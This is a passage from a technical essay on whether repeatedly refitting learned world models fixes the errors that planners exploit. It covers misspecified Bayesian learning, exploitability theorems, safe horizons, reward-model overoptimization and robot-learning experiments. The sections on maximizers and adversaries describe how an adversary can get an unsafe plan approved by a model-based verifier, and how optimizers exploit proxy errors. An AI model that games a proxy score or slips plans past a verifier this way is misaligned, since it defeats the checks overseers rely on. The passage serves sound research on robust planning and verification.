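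Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result for the guardrail carries over in the same way, with the set of closest theories replacing the true one. Their bound on harm would then be weaker, because the guardrail's estimate would eventually be at least as high as the harm that a closest theory predicts, but the true risk could be higher than that estimate.

Several members of the family may also tie for closest to the true dynamics, and the posterior may then keep shifting among them. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of members, and gave an example in which it never converges to a fixed distribution over that set.

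Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate the problem with a fair coin and a family of two candidates, which give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.8. Both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses with 55 heads, the odds are about a million to one in favour of 0.8. A split at least that uneven, in one direction or the other, happens in about 37 per cent of runs and leaves the learner almost certain of a false theory. Later tosses can make it almost certain of the opposite one. Because the numbers of heads and tails become equal again infinitely often, the favoured theory keeps switching for ever.

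If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the 0.8 candidate is closer and the posterior eventually settles on it, but slowly. After 50 tosses, the 0.2 candidate still has about a 6 per cent chance of being ahead. If the true probability were 0.8, that chance would be less than one in a million.

One guarantee holds whether or not the family contains the true dynamics. *Embedded World-Models*, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats each member of the family as an expert and its weight as the learner's trust in it. If an expert starts with weight w, the learner's combined forecast gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the expert gave it. The learner's total log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens, therefore exceeds the expert's by at most ln(1/w). With 1,024 equally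 weighted experts, that limit is about 6.9 nats over the learner's whole life.

Demski and Garrabrant then list what can go wrong for anyone who needs more than this guarantee. The posterior can oscillate for ever. The probabilities may be uncalibrated, so that events given a 20 per cent chance happen much more or less often than that. Estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, estimates of hidden variables may also be bad, and the learner may fail to identify causes. An engineer planning with a world model does need more, because the guarantee covers only predictions about what the learner observes, and not the plans that the optimizer did not choose.

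### When the learner's actions choose the data

The convergence results above assume independent data, which the patching loop does not supply. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two lifts, each of which jams on 60 per cent of trips. The family contains two candidates: L gives the left lift a 10 per cent chance of jamming and the right lift 60 per cent, and R reverses these numbers. While L has more weight, the robot takes the left lift, where R correctly predicts the jam rate and L underestimates it. The evidence therefore shifts towards R until the robot changes lifts, then shifts back towards L.

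The robot averages the two candidates' predictions using their posterior weights. It always chooses the lift for which the leading candidate predicts a 10 per cent chance of a jam, so it never expects more than a 35 per cent chance. The true chance is 60 per cent on every trip. Unlike in the straight-line example, the overestimate doesn't shrink, and it persists without any exploration data. If there were also a ramp that both candidates correctly predicted would be blocked 40 per cent of the time, the robot would never use it.

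Adding a third candidate that gives each lift a 60 per cent chance of jamming would make the problem realizable. If that candidate had some initial weight, correcting the error about one lift would no longer bring back the error about the other.

*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) is an early economic study of this kind of cycle. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) cite it among works that found economically natural conditions under which beliefs never converge. They also prove that beliefs and actions do converge in a class of problems where states and actions vary continuously and a single number can summarize the learner's beliefs. Learning in misspecified problems can therefore cycle endlessly but doesn't always, and beliefs that converge can still be wrong.

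### Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments

The main experiments in Grünwald and van Ommen's published version (2017) give reason to doubt that a rich family behaves better than the tiny ones in the coin and lift examples. They used ordinary linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of input variables plus random noise. The family included models with 0 to 50 inputs. Only four inputs actually mattered, each with a coefficient of 0.1.

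In the control experiment, the family contained the true model, and Bayesian inference did very well. For the misspecified version, Grünwald and van Ommen replaced about half the data points with "easy" ones, in which every input and the outcome were exactly zero. They doubled the noise variance of the remaining points to keep the average variance the same. Every model in the family assumes equal noise everywhere, so none was true of this data. This misspecification looks harmless, because the family still contained the correct formula for the average outcome and the easy points lay exactly on it.

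As data came in, the posterior nevertheless moved to models with more and more irrelevant inputs. Up to about 100 data points, its squared prediction error averaged roughly three times that of the best model in the family. It was also overconfident, with larger errors than it predicted. It recovered only with very large samples, and took longer when the family allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. When the family was correct, the extra inputs made almost no difference.

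A variant that fits curves is closer to the patching problem. The true average outcome was zero everywhere, and the family contained polynomials of degree up to 50. After 100 data points, the posterior's average curve had bumps where the true curve was flat. An optimizer searching that curve for the best input would choose the top of a bump.

This happens because a mixture of bad models can predict better than the best single model. Many different wiggly curves pass close to the easy point at zero and spread apart elsewhere. Their mixture predicts small noise at zero and large noise away from it, which is roughly the true pattern, and no single member of the family can express that. The mixture's probabilities therefore score well, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to the curves in it, even though each one predicts the average outcome poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.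 It can't happen if the family already contains every mixture of its members, but for ordinary regression such a family would be impractically large.

Hypercompression can also be detected. In one run, after about 90 data points, the mixture had outscored the best single model by a margin that would have a probability of less than one in ten trillion if the family and prior were right. Someone who checked for this would have known that an assumption was false, though they couldn't have identified which one from the score alone.

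The experiments suggest, but don't prove, that the posterior might never recover with unlimited inputs. Grünwald and Langford proved such a result in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem, in which the posterior keeps most of its weight on bad models forever, while the particular bad model keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues' remark about the closest theories therefore needs extra conditions when the family is infinite.

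It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their test case was "evilly chosen", and the effect was smaller when the easy points were slightly noisy. But they also cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide that found the same kind of overfitting in daily temperatures at Seattle's airport and in air-pollution measurements from London.

Their repair, SafeBayes, gives each observation less weight by raising its probability to a power η between 0 and 1. It chooses η by checking how well individual models drawn from the posterior would have predicted each new data point, so a good mixture of bad models gains no advantage. In the polynomial experiment, this gave an η of about 0.4. SafeBayes did much better than standard Bayes when the family was wrong and, in the main experiment, only slightly worse when the family was right.

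However, it recovers the best member of the family. In these regressions, that member predicts the average outcome correctly, so finding it is enough. In the payoff example, the best member is still a straight line, and the optimizer would still go to one of its ends.

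## Can a strong enough optimizer always find the remaining errors?

In the straight-line example, the optimizer found the model's errors easily because a sloping line is always highest at one of its two ends. A model of a robot or a factory covers far more plans than any search can try, and many of its errors affect no plan that scores well. So even if errors survive every patch, an optimizer may never try the plans they affect, or may reject those plans because they score too low.

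### A reversed pair always exists

The most sweeping result on the other side is the theorem from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentioned earlier. Unless a model ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or every policy scores the same, some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

M(π) > M(π′) and R(π′) > R(π).

Here M is the reward that the model predicts for a policy, and R is the average reward the policy would really earn. The theorem applies to every policy set that contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with every policy that differs from it only slightly. Looking only at sensible policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of policies that, in each state, choose one action at least 99 per cent of the time.

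To see why, we can picture policies as points on a map, with expected reward as the height of the ground. The gradient at each point is the direction of steepest climb. Suppose that at one point the model's gradient points due north, while the true gradient points 10 degrees east of north. A small enough step 85 degrees west of north goes slightly uphill in the model, because it is less than 90 degrees from the model's gradient, but slightly downhill in reality, because it is 95 degrees from the true gradient. The policies at the start and end of that step are a reversed pair. Such a step exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions.

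The model can be free of exploits only if the gradients of its predicted expected reward and the true expected reward point the same way throughout the open subset. In a finite problem, expected reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so gradients that are aligned in one small region are aligned everywhere. Any policy change that leaves the predicted reward constant then leaves the true reward constant too. Because the two rewards also increase together, they rank all policies identically.

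### What the theorem leaves open

An optimizer that trusts the model in this picture walks north, not 85 degrees west of north, and in reality it gains 98 per cent of the height it would have gained by stepping in the best direction. The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but the optimizer can still make a good choice, or even the best one.

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes that take 60, 80 and 90 seconds, and its model predicts 60, 95 and 85. The optimizer correctly picks the 60-second route, so no time is lost even though the model reverses the other two. The result for near-optimal policies doesn't change this. Suppose two policies each use the best route 99 per cent of the time, and for the remaining 1 per cent one uses the 80-second route and the other uses the 90-second route. They average 60.2 and 60.3 seconds, while the model predicts 60.35 and 60.25. The model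 ranks these two excellent policies in the wrong order, but their true averages differ by only a tenth of a second.

The proof applies only to problems with finitely many states and actions, which leaves out most robots. It also requires a continuous range of policies. A verifier that compares twelve fixed plans may rank them all correctly with an imperfect model. The paper leaves open when a task and a finite list of policies allow this.

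The theorem's main limitation for the question of whether patching ends is that it holds for any imperfect model, including one from a family that contains the truth. A robot's true slip rate might be 10 per cent, and its model might estimate 9.98 per cent after a million steps. That model will usually still rank some pair of policies wrongly, and so will the model fitted after two million steps. If patching ends only when no pair is ranked wrongly, it fails to end in many realizable problems as well as in misspecified ones. The two cases differ in how large the ranking reversals remain.

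### The safe horizon

The same paper bounds their size. Let δ be the model's worst error at any state and action, measured as the probability it assigns to the wrong next states. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and can walk in two ways. The safe walk never fails, while the risky walk has a 1 per cent chance at each step of making the robot fall over for good. The model has their risks swapped, so δ is 0.01. If the effective horizon is 11 steps, the model predicts a total reward of 11 for the risky walk and 10 for the safe one, but the true values are 10 and 11. At a horizon of 101 steps, it predicts 101 for the risky walk, which really earns 50.5.

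No model with the same δ can do worse than this one. If h is the effective horizon and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model misjudges the value of any policy by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

A reversed pair in which both gaps exceed ε requires two misjudgements that add up to more than 2ε, so B must be greater than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon, the longest horizon at which such a pair is impossible:

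H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If ε is 1, the most a single step can earn, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 then allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101.

Under this formula, if the family is misspecified in a way that keeps δ at 0.01 or above, patching cannot raise the guaranteed horizon above 11 steps. If the problem is realizable and the data cover every state and action, δ shrinks towards zero and the guaranteed horizon grows without limit, but slowly. When δ falls in proportion to 1/√m for m observations, the horizon grows roughly with the fourth root of m, so planning ten times as far ahead takes about 10,000 times as much data.

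Within the safe horizon, the guarantee is also stronger than the definition of ε-exploitability requires. The model's predicted value for every policy is within ε of the true value, so the policy with the highest predicted value is at most 2ε worse than the best policy. Choosing it therefore cannot lead to a larger loss, even when its predicted value is only slightly higher than another policy's.

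The result's weakness is that δ is the worst error anywhere, including places that no sensible policy visits. If a model predicts a single next state with certainty and gets it wrong in one corner of one room, its δ is 1 and its safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps, even if every other prediction is perfect.

### How selection favours errors

The safe horizon is based on a worst-case assumption about which errors matter. A real optimizer picks the plan with the highest predicted score, which favours plans whose scores are inflated by the model's errors, even if the optimizer has no information about where the model is wrong.

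Suppose N plans are equally good in reality, and the model's error for each is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The plan with the highest score is then the one with the largest error in its favour. The table shows the average size of that error in standard deviations. The middle column uses a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a paper on the extremes of normal samples. The last column is for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which an error ten times larger is only a thousand times rarer.

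| Plans compared | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 155 |

When errors are normally distributed, searching more plans adds very little error. Nobel's lecture notes *Gaussian Extreme Values* (2023) show that the expected largest error among N plans is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or 7.4 for a trillion plans. This limit holds even when the errors are not independent, as they won't be for similar plans. It does not apply to heavy-tailed errors, where the plan that looks best out of a million usually does so because of an extreme error.

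A wider search can find a better plan even as the model overestimates that plan by more. If the plans' true values are normally distributed and vary as widely as the model's errors, choosing the top-scoring plan favors high true value and overestimation equally. The top-scoring plan out of 100 is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the model overrates it by another 1.8. Out of a million, both figures rise to 3.4. An engineer who saw only the growing gap between prediction and result might wrongly conclude that the wider search was doing harm.

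This reassuring result depends on the errors being independent of true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a study of the learned reward models used to train language models, proves that light-tailed errors independent of true value do not cause overoptimization, meaning a fall in true value as optimization increases. It also gives a counterexample in which the errors are light-tailed but not independent. The proxy score is exact except for options whose true value is within one standard deviation of average, where it has normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. Nearly all options with extremely high scores are then mediocre ones with large errors, so their average true value stays within one standard deviation of the overall average, however high the score.

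Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined reward models whose scores were light-tailed, and therefore suggests that dependence between error and quality is the likely explanation.

Learned world models' errors are probably dependent in the same way. People who record data for a robot rarely drive it into walls on purpose, so the model has few examples of crashes and may be most wrong about the plans that end worst.

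### Maximizers and adversaries

Even an optimizer with unlimited computing power returns only the plan that the model ranks highest. It finds an error only if the model overrates a bad plan enough to rank it above every good one. The hospital robot never tried the blocked ramp while the 60-second corridor was open, because the model predicted that the ramp would take 70 seconds.

An adversary searches for the errors themselves. Suppose a verifier uses the same model and approves any route with a predicted time under 75 seconds. Someone who knows that the ramp is blocked can submit the ramp route and get it approved. Their plan only has to meet the threshold, whereas a maximizer's exploit has to beat every honest plan. But unlike the maximizer, the adversary needs information about reality, because the model's scores don't show where they are wrong.

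*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) builds a mild adversary of this sort. It takes a recorded state and action and changes both slightly in whatever direction moves the model's prediction furthest from the recorded next state. The search does not depend on whether the change makes the plan look better or worse, so it finds pessimistic errors as readily as optimistic ones. It identifies errors only approximately, because a changed action would really lead to a next state slightly different from the recorded one.

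A strong enough optimizer therefore won't necessarily find the remaining errors if it has one fixed task. It becomes more likely to find them as tasks are added, because each new goal, closed corridor or starting point makes a different plan rank highest. If a verifier accepts plans from anyone, its designers have to consider from the start whether a strong enough adversary would find the remaining errors.

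### When the search exploits the model

Several recent experiments hold a world model fixed and change only the planner. Most include the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results, samples new sequences around these, and repeats. The usual alternative is gradient planning, which starts from a candidate plan and repeatedly adjusts every action in the direction that most improves the predicted result.

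Agrawal and colleagues compared gradient planning with CEM in a simulated maze. During gradient planning, the predicted distance to the goal fell while the true distance did not, so the gap kept growing. With CEM there was practically no gap. They suggest that gradient steps move a plan smoothly into states that the training data don't include.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient planning with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. They restored the simulator to 720 saved states and ran the plans that the search had reached after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps. The true error, a measure of how far the robot ended from its target, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the model's overoptimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7. Each gradient step is the sum of a part that reduces the true error and a part that increases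 the model's overoptimism, and in this experiment the useful part ran out early. The later steps were mostly wasted, but they didn't make the plans much worse.

They also tested whether the model could still distinguish good plans from bad ones, giving it eight at a time from the same source. When the plans were action sequences recorded in the training data, it picked the truly best one 27 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. When they were the winners of eight separate gradient searches against the model, it picked the best one 12 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Its average overoptimism was 17.4 for the search winners, compared with 1.9 for the recorded sequences.

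Liu and colleagues then restricted the search by training a separate network to propose plausible plans for reaching a given goal and using the world model to choose among them. Across three world models, success in the maze rose from 67.6 per cent with gradient planning to 78.7 per cent, with about an eightieth of the computation. Adding five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal, raised success to 89.1 per cent. The world models still had errors, but the planner rarely reached them.

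How a planner uses its samples to choose actions also matters. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared CEM, which carries out the average of its best samples, with NG, which carries out the single best-scoring sample. The task, Push-T, is to push a T-shaped block into a target position. In the "held" versions, the planner repeats each sampled action for five steps, which lets one sample travel further in one direction. Costs are medians over 24 tasks.

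| Planner | Moves outside training range | Cost the model predicted | Cost in reality | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CEM | None | 0.09 | 0.15 | 17 of 24 |
| Held CEM | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 21 of 24 |
| Ordinary NG | 5.6% | 0.12 | 0.28 | 11 of 24 |
| Held NG | 35.4% | 0.13 | 0.54 | 6 of 24 |

Held NG plans ended with a cost four times as high as the model predicted, and more than a third of their moves were larger than any in the training data. Averaging pulls extreme samples towards the middle, but it may not account for the whole difference between the two planners, because they also choose their samples differently.

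### When more search helps

Other measurements on fixed models show the opposite. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, increased CEM's search on Push-T from 320 sampled sequences to 9,000. Success with a single plan rose from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent, although the model's scores were no more accurate than before. In the final round of the larger search, the top-scoring sequence and one picked at random each succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time. The scores had guided the search to a good region of plans but no longer helped to choose among the plans within it.

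Some of the planners' success in such tests comes from replanning after new observations. In Zhang and Li's maze test, the planner's success rate rose from 77.1 to 91.0 per cent when it carried out part of its plan, observed the result and planned again. A verifier that has to approve a complete plan in advance can't use later observations to correct mistakes.

Yin and colleagues found that many apparent failures of world models are failures of search. With the same three models and the same number of predictions, switching from ordinary CEM to the held version cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. Ordinary CEM had stayed within the training range on the 24 tasks in the table, which suggests that the held version did better by finding better plans rather than by avoiding exploits.

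Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, distinguish two kinds of planning error. A ranking error occurs when the model rates a plan above one that does better in reality, and a search error occurs when the planner misses a plan that the model rates higher. More optimization can reduce only search errors, and it may expose more ranking errors. To see which effect is larger, they added gradient steps to CEM on 52 fixed models and compared this with using the same planning budget for extra samples. In the ten models where the gradient steps had raised predicted scores most, the real return also rose, by an average of 67.8 points per episode. In the other 42, the average change was 0.2 points, though a few did noticeably worse.

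Ranking errors can still lead to worse plans without producing an exploit. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues replaced the model's choice of the best 32 samples with the truly best 32, but only in the first of four rounds. The plan that CEM finally selected improved on average in all 12 combinations of task and training run. An early mistake had steered the search away from good plans that the model would have scored well if the search had reached them.

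*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) reports a case where extra optimization turned success into failure. A planner solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 test cases with 4, 8 and 12 updates to one planning decision, respectively. In one of the two cases that changed, the predicted cost fell from 19.7 to 10.3 as the outcome went from success to failure. Both cases came from the same scene, so they illustrate the danger but give little evidence of how common it is.

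Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for exploitation in a safety task and found little sign of it. A simulated robot used a model fitted to recorded data to reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas. Younger compared two sampling planners with two that use the model's gradients. Every planner overestimated its future reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 with a ten-step horizon and by 2.41 to 2.56 with a 30-step horizon. Most of this overestimate probably comes from the model's estimate of long-term reward, which Younger fitted to the better outcomes in the data. An error that inflates all plans equally doesn't change which one the optimizer picks.

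The model also predicted the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planners used this prediction much like a verifier, to check whether a plan was safe. Between 93 and 98 per cent of each planner's violations came shortly after a plan that had failed the check, so the planner had usually run out of plans that passed, rather than chosen an unsafe plan that passed. In 720 episodes per planner, the two sampling planners had 5 and 6 violations with no failed check shortly before them when they tried 512 sequences per round, and 7 and 13 when they tried 128 times as many. We would expect a rise if a stronger search finds more of the check's errors, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

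## Can patching work with the wrong family, and how would one know?

In those experiments the world model stayed fixed while an optimizer searched it. In the patching loop the model changes after each failure, so it may become accurate where the optimizer searches even if no model in the family is correct. Ross and Bagnell proved a version of this in 2012. Their result is the main challenge to the view that patching ends in realizable problems and never ends in misspecified ones.

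Their algorithm extends DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an earlier method for training a policy to imitate an expert. It needs an exploration distribution, written ν, which is a source of states and actions that the engineers choose in advance. For a helicopter, ν could be flights by an expert controller. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the optimizer on the current model to get a policy.
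2. Draw half of the round's states and actions from ν, and the other half from runs of the new policy on the real system.
3. Add what the real system did to a pooled dataset, which keeps everything from earlier rounds.
4. Refit the model to the pooled data.

Unlike the basic loop, this version adds data from every policy, whether or not it failed, and it never stops collecting exploration data.

### A bound that doesn't assume the truth

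After N rounds the engineers have N policies. Let π̂ be the one that costs least in reality, and let π̄ be a mixture that picks one of the N at random before each run. For any rival policy π′,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π̄) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + C · H · [ε_mdl + ε_rgt].

J is again the expected cost in reality, and ε_oc is the loss from imperfect search, now averaged over the rounds. ε_mdl is the modelling error of the best single member of the family on the pooled data. If each step costs between 0 and 1, H equals γ/(1−γ)².

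The term ε_rgt is called regret. The engineers must choose each round's model before seeing that round's data. Regret measures how much worse these models do on the new data, on average, than the member of the family that fits the whole pool best. For families such as linear models, refitting to all the data so far makes regret shrink to zero, typically in proportion to 1/√N. The modelling error doesn't shrink this way, so it is what remains after many rounds.

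The coverage factor C is the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of how often the rival visits a pair divided by how often ν supplies it. If the two frequencies match for every pair, C is 1. If ν supplies some pair a tenth as often as the rival visits it, C is at least 10.

In the earlier bound for a single batch of data, C also depended on the states that the learned policy would visit, which could make it enormous. The new bound avoids this because half of each round's data comes from the learned policy's own runs. A model's prediction of a policy's total cost is wrong by at most H/2 times the model's average error on the states and actions that the policy visits. Comparing the learned policy with the rival involves two such errors, one for each policy. The learned policy's runs directly measure the model's average error on the states and actions that policy visits. The other half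 of the data comes from ν, which covers the rival's states up to a factor of C. Together, the two prediction errors are at most C · H times the model's average error on the round's data.

The table shows the remaining penalty, C · H · ε_mdl, with perfect coverage (C = 1) and ε_mdl = 0.01. An error of 0.01 means the best model puts half a per cent of its probability on the wrong next states.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | H | Penalty | Highest possible total cost |
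|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 90 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9,900 | 99 | 100 |

The guarantee is useful at the shorter horizon but excludes almost nothing at the longer one. If the rival's own cost is 1 or more, even a policy that incurs the full cost at every step of the longer horizon satisfies the bound. Reducing the penalty to 1 would require reducing the modelling error to about 0.0001. The safe horizon also shrinks because the total effect of small errors at each step grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

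The bound limits average cost, so it allows rare disasters. Suppose the rival has zero cost and the penalty is 0.9, where the maximum cost is 10. A policy that has zero cost in 91 per cent of runs and a cost of 10 in the other 9 per cent satisfies the bound. An engineer who cares about the worst run would need a different guarantee, or a cost scale on which a disaster outweighs everything else. Using such a scale would make H larger.

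The bound also applies only to the best policy in the sequence and to the random mixture. To find the best policy, the engineers have to test the policies in reality, and the mixture may include early ones that crash. Ross and Bagnell expect the last policy to do about as well, since its model has the most data, and their experiments support this. They can prove it only if the states that successive policies visit settle into a small region, which may not happen. In the straight-line example, exploration keeps the modelling error large, so the bound is too loose to rule out that the optimizer keeps choosing badly forever.

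This result is less useful to a verifier than to a planner, because the bound doesn't limit the model's errors in states that only someone else's plan would reach.

### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. The model family contained only linear models, although the helicopter's dynamics are nonlinear. In one of two hovering tests, the controls also took effect one time step late. The models received only the current state, so none could represent this delay.

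The experiments compared the loop with batch fitting, which takes all its data from ν, and tried three choices of ν: flights by an expert controller, the same flights with random noise in the controls, and random variations around the target position. Every method collected 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

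The loop learned to hover well with all three choices of ν, with and without the delay. Batch fitting did well with only one choice in each test. The loop's policy also eventually beat the expert controller, which came from a linear approximation to the true dynamics around the hovering position. Noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that position, to states where the approximation was less accurate. The loop found a linear model that suited the states its own policy visited.

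New data shifts a misspecified fit, which kept the straight line swinging back and forth, but here the same effect helped the engineers. Hovering probably helped too, because a successful policy stays in a small region, where a straight line approximates a smooth curve well.

The third method in the comparison, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2005, uses expert data only in the first round and then adds data only from its own policies. Abbeel and Ng had proved that, for systems that are linear or have finitely many states, the method matches the expert if the family contains the true dynamics. In the helicopter tests it improved at first and then stopped improving. After 100 rounds of equal size, the expert data make up only 1 per cent of the pool, so a misspecified model can fit the whole pool better by being less accurate on the expert data, a trade-off that does not arise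 when the family contains the true dynamics.

Ross and Bagnell also tried a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter flies four circles with its nose pointing at the centre. This test had noise but no delay, and the linear models could change over time. The loop again did well with every choice of ν and outperformed batch fitting.

These experiments refute the claim that a wrong family always makes patching fail. They are weaker evidence about strong optimizers, because a controller computed from a linear model has few ways to exploit that model.

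### Reading the record for signs of a wrong family

Ross and Bagnell conclude from their bound that either the loop finds good policies or no model in the family has low error on the pooled data. In the second case, they write, "we need a better model class". Batch fitting doesn't allow this diagnosis, because a model can fit its training data closely and still produce a bad policy.

Engineers can therefore use their patching record to test for misspecification. After many rounds, they check how well the policies perform and how well the best model fits the pool.

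| Policies in reality | Best model's error on the pool | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | Any remaining errors do little harm on this task |
| Good | High | The model is wrong in ways that don't affect the chosen plans |
| Bad | High | The family is wrong, or the fitting procedure missed its best member |
| Bad | Low | The search was poor, ν missed the good policies, or there were too few rounds |

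A good result doesn't show that the family contains the truth. The hovering policy was good even though no linear model could represent the delay. The test can only detect misspecification that hurts performance on the task.

Noise makes the test harder to apply. Engineers observe outcomes rather than probabilities, so they measure fit by log loss. This loss is high whenever outcomes are hard to predict, and even a perfect model of a fair coin has a log loss of 0.69 nats per toss. To isolate the modelling error, the engineers would have to subtract the loss of the true dynamics, which they don't know. They would also have to measure the difference very precisely. Ross and Bagnell convert log loss to the error in their bound through a square root, so an excess loss of only 0.00005 nats per transition allows an error of 0.01. By the arithmetic used earlier for slip rates, the engineers would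 need about 138,000 transitions to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against a model with that excess.

One way around this is to put the real system in the same state many times, take the same action each time, and measure how much the outcome varies. Another is to fit a richer family and see whether it predicts new data better. In the delayed hovering test, a model that also received the previous control input could have represented the delay. If adding that input had clearly improved the predictions, the engineers would have learned what the original family lacked.

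A model with low average error can also be wrong about the one decision that matters. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the 2012 work, gives an example in which one state, B, carries a much larger penalty than the others, and avoiding it depends on the action taken at another state, A. One of the family's two models is correct only at A, and the other is correct everywhere else. Fitting by prediction error selects the second. Patching would not change this as long as A made up a small share of the data, because the second model would still have the lower average error.

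Vemula and colleagues propose changing the measure of fit instead of the family. Their method compares the expected future cost of the predicted next state with that of the observed one, so an error counts only if it changes the cost. In the example, this favours the model that is right about A. However, the future costs come from the learned model, so an error in them can distort the fit. In simulated benchmarks, the method learned more than existing methods from the same amount of data.

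Another sign of misspecification is an old exploit that comes back. If the dynamics are deterministic and the family contains them, a model that fits all the pooled data exactly can't repeat a mistake already in the pool. A misspecified model can repeat old mistakes, because fixing one error may bring back another. Engineers can check for this by testing each new model on every recorded exploit.

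*PROWL* (2026) automates a check of this kind. An explorer policy looks for action sequences whose outcomes the world model predicts badly, and the program stores them in a pool. It periodically retrains the world model on an equal mixture of these failures and passively collected data, then rescores every stored sequence, lowering the priority of solved cases and raising that of unsolved ones. If a case keeps returning to the top after being solved, that would suggest that the model can't fit all the corrections at once. The cause might still be the training method, since neural networks often get worse at old tasks as they learn new ones. Retraining from scratch on the whole pool would help to distinguish a limit of the model from a problem with the training method.

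### What a clean record proves

Suppose the engineers stop refitting, run 3,000 independent searches against the final model, carry out every resulting plan in reality, and find no exploit. If the true rate of exploits were 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be about 5 per cent, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below roughly 0.1 per cent.

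This limit applies only to searches with the same optimizer, mix of tasks and fitted model. In the maze experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, gradient planning exploited a model that the cross-entropy method hardly exploited, so finding no exploits with one planner would have been poor evidence about the other. The count has to start again after the model is refitted, because the patch may have introduced new errors. The limit also doesn't hold against an adversary, since an adversary can submit the one plan in ten thousand that fails.

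Testing is also slow. At one minute per plan, 3,000 trials take 50 hours on a real robot. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials, or nearly six years of continuous running.

### Patching experiments in 2026

Repeated patching is now common in robot learning. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes several systems that alternate between correcting a learned simulator with real data and improving a policy inside it. *Rollback* (2026) keeps retraining the world model for as long as the policy is learning, because an improving policy drifts towards the states that the model's training data cover least. For example, expert demonstrations contain few of the contacts that a failing policy produces, so the model may predict that a block stays upright when it should topple, and the search will count the attempt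 as a success.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a patching loop to a real robot arm on five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, opening books and scooping snacks into a bowl. They recorded the policy's attempts, including many failures, and added them to a growing dataset. They refitted the world model on this dataset and its original training data, then trained the policy on real and simulated successes. The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points. Training on simulated runs accounted for 11.6 of those points, so most of the gain apparently came from the real runs.

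Their policy training also limits exploitation. The policy learns only by copying successful runs, which Guo and colleagues show is approximately the same as optimizing reward with a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy. A search without such a penalty might find errors in the same world model that this policy never reached.

Amigo and colleagues looked for errors by training policies that exploited the model and by having people explore it in virtual reality. When people noticed the model behaving wrongly, they recorded more data there. A person can notice that the model wrongly makes a task look impossible, an error that an optimizer would avoid. The exploit rounds contributed 21 per cent of the final 20.9 hours of data for the G1, and the rest came from unstructured play. This play data kept the pool broad, which Ross and Bagnell consider crucial when the family is wrong, although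 they would make broad data half of the pool.

Sommer and Schilling provide the most informative record because they report two rounds separately. In each round they collected 3,600 episodes with their current planners, mixed these equally with the original expert data, and retrained both the world model and the planner. The rise from 66.6 to 84.8 mentioned earlier was for the world model PLDM, on a score that discounts the 56 per cent of tasks that a motionless robot passes. Counting all tasks, success rose from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with PLDM and from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with the other world model, LeWM.

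These are the results of whichever round did better on separate validation tasks:

| World model | Validation success after round 1 | Validation success after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 83.25% | 90.33% |
| LeWM | 93.00% | 92.75% |

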